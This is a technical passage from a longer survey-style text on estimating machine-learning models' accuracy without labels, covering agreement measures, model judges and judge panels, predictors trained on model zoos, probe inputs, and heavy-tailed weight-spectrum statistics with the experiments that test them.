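CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, if two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, they should both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 79%, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.39. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. Goel and colleagues compared models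 of similar accuracy from different developers and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. Calculating CAPA requires the correct answers.

A second model can catch many of a model's consistent errors, even though two models' errors often match when both are wrong. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error in Tan and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This figure seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results, but it includes questions that Llama answered correctly, whereas Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Free text also allows many more wrong answers than multiple choice does.

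Shared mistakes limit the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes did not show which one.

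### Estimating accuracy with a model as judge

Suppose the engineer has a judge model answer every question, and marks the examined model's answer as right when the two match. The estimated accuracy then differs from the true accuracy by

(share where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where only the examined model is right).

For example, a judge might be 80% accurate and the examined model 60% accurate. If both are right on 55% of the questions, only the examined model is right on 5%. If they also give the same wrong answer on 9%, they agree on 64%, so the estimate is four points too high. With the same judge, an examined model that is 90% accurate might be the only one right on 14% of the questions. If the two share a wrong answer on 4%, the estimate is 80%, ten points too low. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves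 and underrated more accurate ones.

A judge can also grade an answer without writing its own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the true accuracy was 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and 51% for Llama-3.1-70B. The judge therefore scored both models much too high and ranked them in the wrong order. Across all nine judges, models whose answers resembled the judge's got higher marks, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

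The best result for this approach comes from easier questions. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) report a correlation of 0.86 between judges' scores and whether the answers were correct. Three judges, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 573 answers that three other models gave to science questions from two public datasets. The answering models' average scores were 96%, 92% and 84%, and their true accuracies were 97%, 94% and 83%.

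This shows that strong judges can estimate accuracy well on questions of this kind. But the three judges agreed on every answer, so the panel was no more accurate than a single judge. The published accuracies imply that only about 49 of the 573 answers were wrong, so this is a small test of whether the judges can find mistakes.

On summarisation, the panel's correlation with the reference measure was only 0.23. That measure scores a summary by its similarity to a reference text, so some of the disagreement may come from the measure. Even so, the engineer can't infer from the 0.86 how well judges would grade answers about the company's returns policy, which may not have been in the judges' training data.

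### Ranking models with a panel of judges

As with classifiers, ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used models as judges to score other models' safety. The more reliable judges agreed on which models were safer but often differed in the absolute scores they gave.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the judges' reliability and the models' quality together. Each judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. If models i and j have quality scores s(i) and s(j), and judge k has reliability γ(k), then

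probability that judge k chooses model i = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(k) × (s(i) − s(j)))).

If two models' scores differ by 1, a judge with reliability 3 chooses the better model 95% of the time, while one with reliability 0.05 does so 51% of the time. A fitting procedure looks for the scores and reliabilities that make the observed choices most probable. It gives more weight to judges whose choices follow the common order and very little to those that choose almost at random.

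Xu and colleagues prove that the choices determine the scores only up to a shift and a change of scale. For example, doubling every score and halving every reliability leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The method therefore cannot produce an accuracy figure, however many comparisons it has. As with agreement rates, the reverse solution fits equally well, here with the sign of every score and reliability flipped, so the method assumes that every judge tends to favour the better model.

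One experiment compared the method's ranking of chatbots with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. With ten model judges, the rank correlation was 0.996, compared with 0.970 when every judge had equal weight. The improvement was small because equal weights already worked well.

Another check is whether a judge's choices contradict each other. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't be following any single ranking. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a similar model to rank pieces of text, and find that the model's reliability estimates closely match how well judges avoid such cycles. Avoiding cycles shows that a judge is consistent but not that it is correct, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would also avoid them.

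CoEval includes a simpler method that gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel and to questions on which the models' scores vary most. On science questions with known answers, this weighting raised the rank correlation with the true order of 13 models from 0.88 to 0.95.

Apartsin and Aperstein also added bad judges to a panel of four competent ones to see when the weighting would fail. Six judges that scored at random did little harm, because they didn't agree with one another. Five judges that all made the same systematic error outvoted the competent ones and reversed the ranking. Xu and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, since it assumes that judges' errors are independent once their reliability is known.

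The engineer could use a panel from several developers to choose among candidate models, but would still need labelled answers to find out how often the chosen one is wrong.

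## Predictors trained on large collections of models

The methods so far use a model's outputs, but another approach uses its weights. A researcher trains thousands of models, measures each one's accuracy on a labelled test set, and then trains a predictor to estimate accuracy from weights, with each model serving as one labelled example. Researchers call such a collection a model zoo and the field weight-space learning. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes the field as treating weights as a domain to analyse, not only as the end product of training.

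For the engineer with the downloaded email classifier, the attraction is that a finished predictor needs no emails at all.

### 120,000 small networks

In the best-known early experiment, *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues at Google trained about 30,000 image classifiers on each of four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. All the classifiers had the same architecture, with only 4,970 weights, but each was trained with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, the scale of the starting weights and the share of the training examples used.

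For each of the four layers, they calculated seven statistics of the weights: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles. They did the same for the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its neurons' inputs. This gives 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per classifier. They then trained predictors on 15,000 classifiers from one dataset and tested them on the rest.

Each predictor's score is its R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of its mean squared error to the mean squared error of always guessing the average accuracy. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0. These are the results for CIFAR-10.

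| What the predictor used | Linear predictor | Many decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Seven statistics of the whole network | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Final layer's weights only | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 56 per-layer statistics | 0.73 | 0.98 |

R-squared depends on how widely the accuracies vary. If their standard deviation is 15 points, an R-squared of 0.984 means a typical error of about 1.9 points. But for a shortlist of good models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, the same error would give an R-squared of −2.6, much worse than guessing the average. The accuracies in this zoo varied widely. Many classifiers were no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, and the best reached 56%. Much of the task was probably telling failed training runs from successful ones, and people rarely publish models from failed runs.

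The classifiers in the zoo also didn't overfit, so each did about as well on new images as on its training images. A predictor trained on these classifiers can't have learned to detect a large generalisation gap. Unterthiner and colleagues say their data are more likely to explain how networks train than how they generalise.

They used each combination of settings only once, to avoid near-duplicate models. In an earlier study by other researchers, three runs with the same settings had almost the same generalisation gap. If one such run is in the predictor's training data and another is in its test data, the predictor can score well by recognising a near-copy.

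Unterthiner and colleagues claim only that their predictors could still rank classifiers that were trained on a dataset outside the predictor's zoo or had a different architecture. They say the ranking worked "fairly well" for ResNets, which are much larger image networks. A ranking can carry over to a new dataset even when the accuracy figures don't. For example, a network that gives every image the same answer scores 10% on the digits but can score 19% on the house numbers, where the largest class has 19% of the images.

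### Why the order of neurons matters

Suppose the email classifier has two neurons in its middle layer. One responds to "refund" and adds 2 to the complaint score, and the other responds to "thanks" and subtracts 4. The file might list these outgoing weights as (2, −4) or (−4, 2). If the incoming weights swap places too, the classifier gives the same output for every email. This is an example of permutation symmetry, which means that reordering the neurons in a layer rearranges the weights without changing the function.

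Each small network in the Google experiment has three layers of 16 filters, which correspond to neurons. The filters in each layer can be in any of 16! orders, so every network has (16!)³, or about 10⁴⁰, equivalent versions. A predictor that uses the weights position by position has to learn from examples that these versions are equivalent. The mean or median of a layer's weights doesn't depend on their order, which may partly explain why predictors using 56 statistics did slightly better than those using all 4,970 weights.

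But those statistics don't record which neurons connect to which. One family of predictors keeps this information by treating the model as a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight. Each node starts with a short list of numbers and repeatedly updates it by adding up messages from its neighbours. A sum is the same in any order, so reordering the neurons doesn't change the prediction.

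These predictors need a lot of computation because they process every weight. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) reports that all but one of the earlier methods that respect the symmetry were limited to networks with tens of thousands of weights. The exception could handle a model with 111 million weights, but it kept only 5% of the edges and still took more than ten seconds per prediction. The paper's own method reduces the computation by merging the neurons of each layer or block into a single node after a few steps, which let it process image models with up to 86 million weights. A language model with seven billion weights is about 80 times larger than the largest of these.

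### Learned probe inputs

The other family avoids the problem by running the model. A probe is an input chosen for what the model's response to it reveals. It doesn't have to look like a real image or email. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, present a method called HiddenProbe, which works as follows:

1. Start with a set of probes, and run every model in the zoo on them.
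2. Record each model's outputs and the values of its neurons in every layer.
3. Summarise each layer's values in a way that ignores the order of the neurons, and feed the summaries to a small network that predicts accuracy.
4. Compare the predictions with the known accuracies, and adjust both the probes and the small network to reduce the errors.
5. Repeat until the errors stop falling. Then run the unknown model on the finished probes.

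An older method, ProbeGen, uses only the final outputs, so it could examine a hosted model if the service accepted arbitrary inputs and returned probabilities. HiddenProbe requires the weights. With either method, the last step takes at most a few hundred forward passes, and nearly all of the computation goes into building the collection of models.

Sarangi and colleagues compare methods by Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that a method orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A tau of 0.92 means the method orders 96% of pairs correctly. The last column gives the best symmetry-respecting network in their main comparison.

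| Model zoo | HiddenProbe | ProbeGen | Symmetry-respecting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.966 | 0.954 | 0.942 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.935 |
| SVHN | 0.957 | 0.873 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10, one architecture | 0.965 | 0.957 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10, varied architectures | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.885 |
| Small transformers, MNIST | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.911 |
| Small transformers, AG News | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.914 |

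Probing most clearly outperforms symmetry-respecting networks when the architectures vary. AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, is the closest of these to the engineer's problem. HiddenProbe is only slightly ahead of the symmetry-respecting network there, and even simple weight statistics reach a tau of 0.841, meaning they order 92% of pairs correctly.

Sarangi and colleagues also prove that a finite number of probes can identify a model completely. Suppose the architecture is known and has q weights, and the outputs are an analytic function (a strong form of smoothness) of the inputs and weights. Then for almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes, two models that give the same outputs on all the probes give the same outputs on every input. For such a network with 4,970 weights, that is 9,941 probes. If the examiner can also record the hidden layers, a fully connected network needs only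 one more probe than the number of neurons in its widest layer, apart from some exceptional settings of the weights. In practice, 16 to 256 probes are enough for useful predictions.

The theorem fails for networks made of ReLU neurons, which are very common. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and three of them can produce a spike that is zero outside a narrow range. A spike can fit between the probes in any finite set the examiner chooses, so two networks with different spikes can give the same output on every probe and still differ on other inputs. Similarly, a classifier might misbehave only on emails with one rare phrase, and only a probe that triggered that behaviour would reveal it. For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues prove the weaker result that, with enough random probes, any network that matches all the responses is probably close to the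 original on average.

Even where the theorem holds, probing identifies only the function f, not the correct answers y, so it can't rule out the label swap described earlier.

### Recognising the training data

A predictor can also learn to recognise what data a model was trained on if each model in the zoo is labelled with its training dataset instead of its accuracy.

In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 10,000 small image classifiers trained on 20 datasets, including medical scans, aerial photographs and symbols. They trained one network to compress a model's weights into lists of numbers, and another to compress a sample of images into a list of the same length. Training moved a model's lists closer to the list for its own dataset and further from the lists for other datasets.

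To identify a model's training dataset, they looked for the models with the most similar lists. This gave the right dataset 98% of the time, compared with 77% when they trained the first network only to compress weights. The weights therefore carried considerable information about the data even without the matching step. In the reverse test, they started from a sample of images and looked for the nearest model. In 95% of cases, that model had been trained on the dataset the images came from, compared with 90% for TANS, an older method.

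These high scores come from an easy version of the problem. All the models in a zoo had the same architecture, and each training run contributed five copies saved at consecutive epochs (passes through the training data). Unterthiner and colleagues' warning about near-duplicates applies here, because a model's nearest neighbour could be the same model one epoch later. Nearest-neighbour lookup also always returns a dataset that the zoo's models were trained on, even if the unknown model was trained on something else.

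A harder test uses models with the same base model and similar training data. In the Model Jungle benchmark, each model started from one of four pretrained image networks and then trained on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, chosen at random. The task is to predict, for each class, whether the model trained on it, and random guessing is right half the time.

These models are too large for most symmetry-respecting networks, so researchers probe a single layer. They multiply the layer's weight matrix W by learned vectors u, called probes, and give the results to a predictor. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026) prove in *What Linear Probes Miss* that different matrices can give the same results when there are fewer probes than inputs to the layer. For example, with the single probe u = (1, 1), the rows of weights (3, 1) and (2, 2) both give 4. Their method, MVProbe, also uses WᵀWu, which is (12, 4) for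 the first row and (8, 8) for the second, and the corresponding products for the columns of W.

### Displacement from the base model

Models fine-tuned from the same base share most of their weights' structure, and this shared structure carries no information about how their fine-tuning data differed. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the base model's weights before probing. If a weight is 5.00 in the base and 5.02 and 4.97 in two fine-tuned models, the probes work with +0.02 and −0.03. A refined version instead subtracts a learned reference, which starts as the average of the related models in the training collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. ProbeX is the earlier single-layer method, and SupViT, MAE and DINO are vision transformers pretrained in different ways.

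| Method | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight statistics | 65.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| ProbeX | 89.9 | 89.2 | 77.0 | 69.9 |
| MVProbe | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Displacement from the base | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| Displacement from a learned reference | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

The per-layer statistics that predicted accuracy well are nearly useless for this task. Subtracting the base model removes more than half of MVProbe's remaining errors on ResNet but makes no difference on DINO. Subtracting a random matrix of the same size left the ResNet score almost unchanged, at 91.2%, so the gain comes from removing what the models share.

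The refined method needs only a group of models that share a base, so an undocumented model doesn't have to name its own. Shin and colleagues pooled 2,988 models from the three transformer families, removed the family labels and grouped the models by the distances between their weights. The groups matched the true families exactly. When they replaced 10% of each family's training models with models from other families, accuracy fell by 3.6 to 5.3 points.

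These results cover image models and coarse questions about which classes a model trained on. For language models, *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the path from base to fine-tuned weights to estimate the proportions of different kinds of training data.

### Learning from Hugging Face models

Building a model zoo takes a lot of compute, and Hugging Face already has millions of trained models. Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, downloaded 2,000 image models for training and another 200 for validation. The collection had 171 billion weights. The names of 31% of the models did not indicate their architecture, and about half of the models had no information about their training data.

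One approach is to train an encoder, a network that compresses weights into short lists of numbers, together with a second network that rebuilds the weights from those lists. Training requires no accuracy figures or other documentation. The method ignores permutation symmetry, because identifying which reorderings of a model's weights leave its function unchanged requires knowing its architecture.

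To test whether the lists contained information about accuracy, they used laboratory zoos of ResNet-18 models, which are small ResNets. For each zoo, they fitted a linear predictor to models with known results and tested it on others from the same zoo. The table compares R-squared for the Hugging Face encoder and for one trained on a CIFAR-10 zoo.

| Zoo used for the test | Accuracy, zoo encoder | Accuracy, Hugging Face encoder | Generalisation gap, zoo encoder | Generalisation gap, Hugging Face encoder |
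|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The Hugging Face encoder did worse every time, though only slightly on two of the three zoos. The test models included copies saved at seven points between the first and the 25th epoch, and the same lists predicted the epoch with an R-squared of at least 0.90. Some of the success at predicting accuracy may therefore come from detecting how long a model had trained.

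The experiment shows that undocumented models can help train an encoder, but not how to find an undocumented model's accuracy. The final step still needed about 70 models of the same architecture, trained on the same dataset, with known accuracies. Falk and colleagues didn't have accuracies for the Hugging Face models.

### Models from outside the collection

All these predictors assume that the unknown model comes from the same population as the zoo, with a similar architecture, training procedure and kind of data. The predicted accuracy also refers to the test set on which the researchers measured the zoo's models. Unterthiner and colleagues explicitly fix the data distribution, because otherwise accuracy would not be a function of the weights alone. If the model is tested on a different distribution, its true accuracy changes, but its weights and the prediction stay the same.

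The engineer could get a prediction for the company's own mail by training a collection of email classifiers and testing each on labelled company emails. But a few hundred of those labelled emails would be enough to test the downloaded classifier directly. Unterthiner and colleagues also expected testing on held-out labelled examples to be very hard to beat, and they made their predictions from weights because they wanted to understand training. A predictor could still save work for someone screening thousands of models for the same task.

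The predictor still gives an estimate for a model from a different population, but that estimate can be wrong by any amount. This can happen with a classifier that has memorised its training set, if the predictor was trained on a collection with no overfitted models. It can also happen when a network's weights are rescaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it changes the per-layer statistics and may change the predicted accuracy. Methods that record hidden layers have to correct for this rescaling, while methods that probe only the final outputs are unaffected.

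An examiner can check whether the unknown model's weights or probe responses look like those in the zoo. An obvious mismatch is a good reason to reject the estimate, but a match gives no information about the labels in the target data. Researchers can also leave whole datasets or architectures out of the zoo and measure the predictor's errors on the excluded models. This shows how well the predictor transfers to those kinds of model, but the unknown model may be of a different kind.

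Building a zoo of large language models from scratch is impractical. On the single chip assumed earlier, training 1,000 models with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens each would take more than 3,000 years. But an examiner who knew the base model could fine-tune 1,000 copies of it on the same chip in less than two weeks, using a different known set of 10,000 documents for each, and then train a displacement probe to recognise the data. Shin and colleagues call language models the most promising direction for their method, but they tested it only on image models.

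## Surveys of published weights and the experiments that test them

The predictors in the previous section learn from thousands of models how weights relate to accuracy. A simpler method calculates a fixed statistic from one model's weights and treats it as a sign of quality. The best-known statistic is alpha, the tail exponent of a layer's weight spectrum. The engineer could calculate it for the downloaded email classifier in minutes, without any emails or other models. Surveys of published models have found that alpha and related statistics often correlate with accuracy, but experimenters have changed alpha drastically with little effect on accuracy.

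### From a layer's weights to alpha

The weight spectrum describes how strongly a layer amplifies different combinations of its inputs. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, and its weight matrix W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The layer turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of these factors, 9 and 1. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 neurons has 512 eigenvalues, and after training a few are usually much larger than the rest.

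Alpha describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. It is the exponent of a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues above some starting value λ_min is proportional to λ^(−α). If alpha is 2, 10% of the eigenvalues in this tail are more than ten times λ_min. If alpha is 4, only 0.1% are. A low alpha therefore means a heavy tail. With n eigenvalues in the tail, the standard estimate is

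α = 1 + n / (sum over i of ln(λ_i / λ_min)).

For tail eigenvalues of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4, the sum is 2.67 and alpha is about 2.9. Starting the tail at 1.5 leaves three eigenvalues and raises alpha to about 3.4. WeightWatcher, a free program for these calculations, tries many starting values and keeps the one with the best fit. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, average alpha over a model's layers. They leave out any layer with an alpha of 8 or more, because either the power law fits it badly or the layer looks random.

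The formula gives an alpha for almost any list of positive numbers, whether or not they follow a power law. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, compared power laws with other curves. For all 145 layers they examined in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Large, neither a power law nor a log-normal curve fitted significantly better than the other. For 100 small networks they had trained, the log-normal curve fitted significantly better. Alpha can still usefully summarise a tail that isn't a power law, but the choice of starting value then matters more.

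### Why a heavy tail might mean a good model

Before training, a layer's weights are independent random numbers, and the eigenvalues of a large random matrix stay within a predictable band. Training pushes some eigenvalues out of that band. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) summarises six stages that a layer can pass through. The layer starts out random. Next, a few eigenvalues leak out of the band, separate spikes appear, the band itself decays, and a heavy tail forms. In the sixth stage, rank collapse, the layer loses most of its information.

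Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation connects these stages to learning. "Self-regularisation" means that training limits the network's complexity without an explicit penalty. Physical systems with strong correlations at many scales often produce power laws, and Martin and Mahoney take a heavy tail as a sign that a layer has learned similar correlations from its data. A lower alpha should therefore mean a better layer, down to a point. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) use statistical mechanics to argue that this point is 2, and that a layer with a lower alpha has started to overfit. They call their theory semi-empirical because it combines a derivation with assumptions based on observation.

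Researchers disagree on the upper limit of the good range for alpha. Preen and Smith put the range at 2 to 4, and Mason-Williams and colleagues put it at 2 to 6, so a layer with an alpha of 5 is under-trained by the first standard and healthy by the second.

### A survey of hundreds of models

The main evidence for the theory is a 2021 survey of hundreds of public image and language models. The researchers compared statistics of the weights with accuracies that others had reported. Their leading statistic was weighted alpha, which multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results. According to Martin and Mahoney, it predicted trends in quality better than older statistics that depend only on the size of the weights.

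The results were clearest within series of models that shared a basic design. A metric closely related to weighted alpha correctly ranked every model in one series of ResNets by accuracy. The researchers advised caution when comparing very different architectures, because the typical pattern of alphas from layer to layer also differed between them.

Plain alpha was better at spotting a poorly trained model. OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 Small have the same number of layers, but GPT-2 Small learned from more and better data. Statistics based on the size of the weights wrongly favoured GPT, because many of its layers had unusually small weights. Alpha favoured GPT-2 Small, whose layers all had alphas of 6 or less, while some of GPT's reached 12. But alpha did not rank the three larger GPT-2 models, whose averages were 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 in order of size.

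### Trends that reverse when groups are combined

A Simpson's paradox is a trend that holds within each group but reverses when the groups are combined. Martin and Mahoney found one among about 150 image classifiers from a contest to predict generalisation. The organisers had trained classifiers of several depths, varying settings such as the batch size and the penalty on large weights at each depth.

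In the contest's second task, which used house numbers, the better classifiers of any given depth had lower alphas, as the theory predicts. But when the researchers pooled all the depths, the better classifiers had higher alphas. Suppose two shallow classifiers have alphas of 3.0 and 2.6 and accuracies of 80% and 84%, while two deep ones have alphas of 4.0 and 3.6 and accuracies of 90% and 94%. In each pair, the classifier with the lower alpha is more accurate, but both deep classifiers have higher alphas and higher accuracies than the shallow ones.

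Traditional learning theory associates smaller weights with better generalisation. The largest eigenvalue fit this pattern when all the classifiers were pooled, but among classifiers of the same depth, the better ones mostly had larger values. Martin and Mahoney argue that weighted alpha did well in the survey because it combines this statistic, which works across depths, with one that works within them.

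The engineer can avoid this particular mistake because a downloaded model's file shows its depth. But an undocumented model's file may not reveal other groupings, such as those by training data or settings, which can differ even between classifiers with identical architectures.

### Free energy from the final layer

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, try to give the theory a firmer statistical basis in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026). They divide a network into its final layer and the earlier layers, which turn an input into a list of features. They then ask how probable the training answers would be if the features stayed the same but the final layer's weights were drawn at random. The negative logarithm of that probability is the free energy, and a lower value means the features suit the task better.

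Calculating this normally requires the training data. But if the network fits every training answer exactly, using the smallest final weights that can do so, those weights contain the necessary information about how features relate to answers. The remaining terms depend only on the dataset, so they cancel when the examiner compares models trained on the same data. What is left is

free energy = (c / 2m) × (sum of the eigenvalues) − (1 / 2m) × (sum of their logarithms) + ½ ln(2π / c),

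where the eigenvalues are those of WᵀW for the final layer, m is the number of outputs and c is a constant that sets the expected size of the weights. If c is one divided by the average eigenvalue, the formula simplifies to 1.42 plus half the logarithm of the ratio between the ordinary average and the geometric mean. For the eigenvalues 9 and 1, these are 5 and 3, and the free energy is 1.67. For two equal eigenvalues it is 1.42, the lowest possible value.

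This simplified version therefore favours an even spectrum, which seems at odds with a theory in which heavy tails are a good sign. Wilson and colleagues respond that a random layer has a fairly even spectrum but can't fit complicated training data, so the formula should compare only models that have fitted their training data. When they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, the free energy did not separate trained networks from untrained ones. Someone examining an undocumented model can't check whether it fits its training data, or whether two models share a dataset.

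Wilson and colleagues calculated the free energy for image classifiers from torchvision, a standard library, and compared it with accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations. Lower values of each statistic should mean better models, so a correlation near −1 is a good result.

| Statistic | Older ResNet, VGG and DenseNet weights | Current models, excluding the next two groups | Models with dropout before the final layer | Vision transformers |
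|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 0.48 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Weighted alpha | −0.87 | 0.53 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| Alpha | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.08 | 0.77 |
| Largest eigenvalue | −0.89 | 0.35 | −0.66 | −0.31 |

The paper's headline figure of −0.71 leaves out vision transformers and models that use dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The free energy had no useful correlation with accuracy in either group. The positive figure for the older weights comes from pooling different architectures. The free energy worked for the ResNets and DenseNets, but its correlation with accuracy had the wrong sign for the VGG models, which use dropout.

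Weighted alpha predicted accuracy well for the older weights but failed for the current ones. The current weights cover more architectures, but the correlation also weakened among ResNets alone, from −1.00 for the older weights to −0.20 for those in torchvision in May 2026. Wilson and colleagues suggest that makers have since tuned the weights so heavily for accuracy that the old relationship no longer holds.

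For language models, the correlation was −0.66 in the Pythia family and −0.77 in Qwen3.5. Wilson and colleagues list six sizes in each family, from 410 million to 12 billion weights for Pythia and from 2 billion to 397 billion for Qwen3.5. If each correlation uses only those six models, about 9% of random orderings would give a correlation at least as strong as Pythia's, and about 5% would give one at least as strong as Qwen3.5's. Model size could also explain the correlations, because larger models in a family usually score higher, so any statistic that changes steadily with size will correlate with accuracy. Because these models have more outputs than features, Wilson and colleagues used a second version of the formula. Their derivation doesn't justify comparing its values across models with different numbers of features.

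The paper's strongest correlations come from following one network through training. For ResNet50, the free energy had correlations above 0.92 with the test error. But Wilson and colleagues set the constant c from the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error, which someone without test labels can't identify. When they set c from each epoch's own weights, the correlation for image models was very poor. They also report that the test error was lowest when the spectrum reached its theoretically optimal heaviness, but this result is almost automatic because the formula for that optimum contains c, which came from the same epoch. For the Pythia models, both ways of setting c worked, with correlations above 0.96 in the two main examples.

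### Replacing trained layers with random ones

A survey can't show whether a model is good because of its spectrum, so Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this by changing the spectrum and measuring the effect on accuracy. They either re-initialised a layer, restoring its weights from before training, or re-randomised it, drawing new random weights from the same distribution.

The experiments began with 100 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and the average alpha of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. Re-initialising any one of the three layers before the last reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, but often moved that layer's alpha far outside the good range of 2 to 6. Re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing, yet some of the re-randomised layers had alphas near 5. In a sample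 of 10,000 untrained random layers with 512 inputs and 512 neurons, about one in six had an alpha in the good range.

The next table shows the effect of re-randomising single layers of larger published models. Each row gives the average over all layers of one type. For the language models, accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Model and type of layer | Original accuracy | Accuracy afterwards | Average alpha of the new layers | New layers with alpha from 2 to 6 |
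|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (images), attention input | 79.1% | 77.8% | 18.0 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 Large, attention input | 43.9% | 43.6% | 22.9 | 0% |
| Pythia-1B, attention input | 47.7% | 41.6% | 33.6 | 0% |
| ResNet34 (images), downsampling | 73.3% | 15.8% | 6.8 | 43% |

The layers that reduced accuracy the most when re-randomised had the best alphas. Across all the re-randomised layers of a model, the rank correlation between alpha and accuracy was 0.01 for ResNet34, −0.04 for ViT and GPT-2, and −0.13 for GPT-2 Large.

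These near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. They come from comparing random layers with each other. Two random layers of the same shape differ in alpha only by chance, and the theory doesn't imply that such differences matter. Comparing the original layers with their replacements is more informative. In GPT-2 Large, alpha averaged 4.0 over all the original layers and 22.9 over the new attention layers, but the model was almost as accurate as before.

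A defender of alpha could reply that the survey's claim is about ordinary training, which doesn't produce a trained network with one random layer. An alpha of 23 is also a correct sign that the new layer is untrained. It would be a mistake to conclude that the whole model is bad, because the network may hardly use that layer. The survey also averaged alpha over layers. Changing one of 145 alphas from 4 to 23 raises the average by only 0.13, and Martin and Mahoney's averaging rule would exclude that layer.

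The defender could also object that the altered models don't compute quite the same function as the originals. In the digit networks, re-initialising the fourth layer changed about 3% of the predicted labels and noticeably changed the probabilities. Mason-Williams and colleagues call the function "approximately preserved", which is fair for the labels. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so this objection matters little for a statistic meant to predict accuracy. The objection about ordinary training is more serious, and replacing layers can't resolve it.

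### Training with a chosen spectrum

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks whose spectra they set directly. Any weight matrix is a product of three parts: one that sets the input directions, one that stretches each direction by some factor, and one that sets the output directions. The squares of these factors are the eigenvalues. The researchers chose factors that gave each layer a particular alpha, froze them, and trained only the directions.

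Digit networks trained with alphas of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20, ten in each group, showed no statistically meaningful difference in accuracy. The group with the highest alphas reached 90.2%, well below the 96.8% of the ordinary networks, so freezing the factors reduced accuracy, but the reduction didn't depend on alpha.

Another experiment is closer to ordinary training. The researchers started with every stretch factor equal to 1 and trained different parts of the matrices.

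| Parts that changed in training | Final accuracy | Final average alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch factors only | 37.2% | 10 |
| Directions only | 95.5% | About 100,000 |
| Both | 97.5% | 34 |

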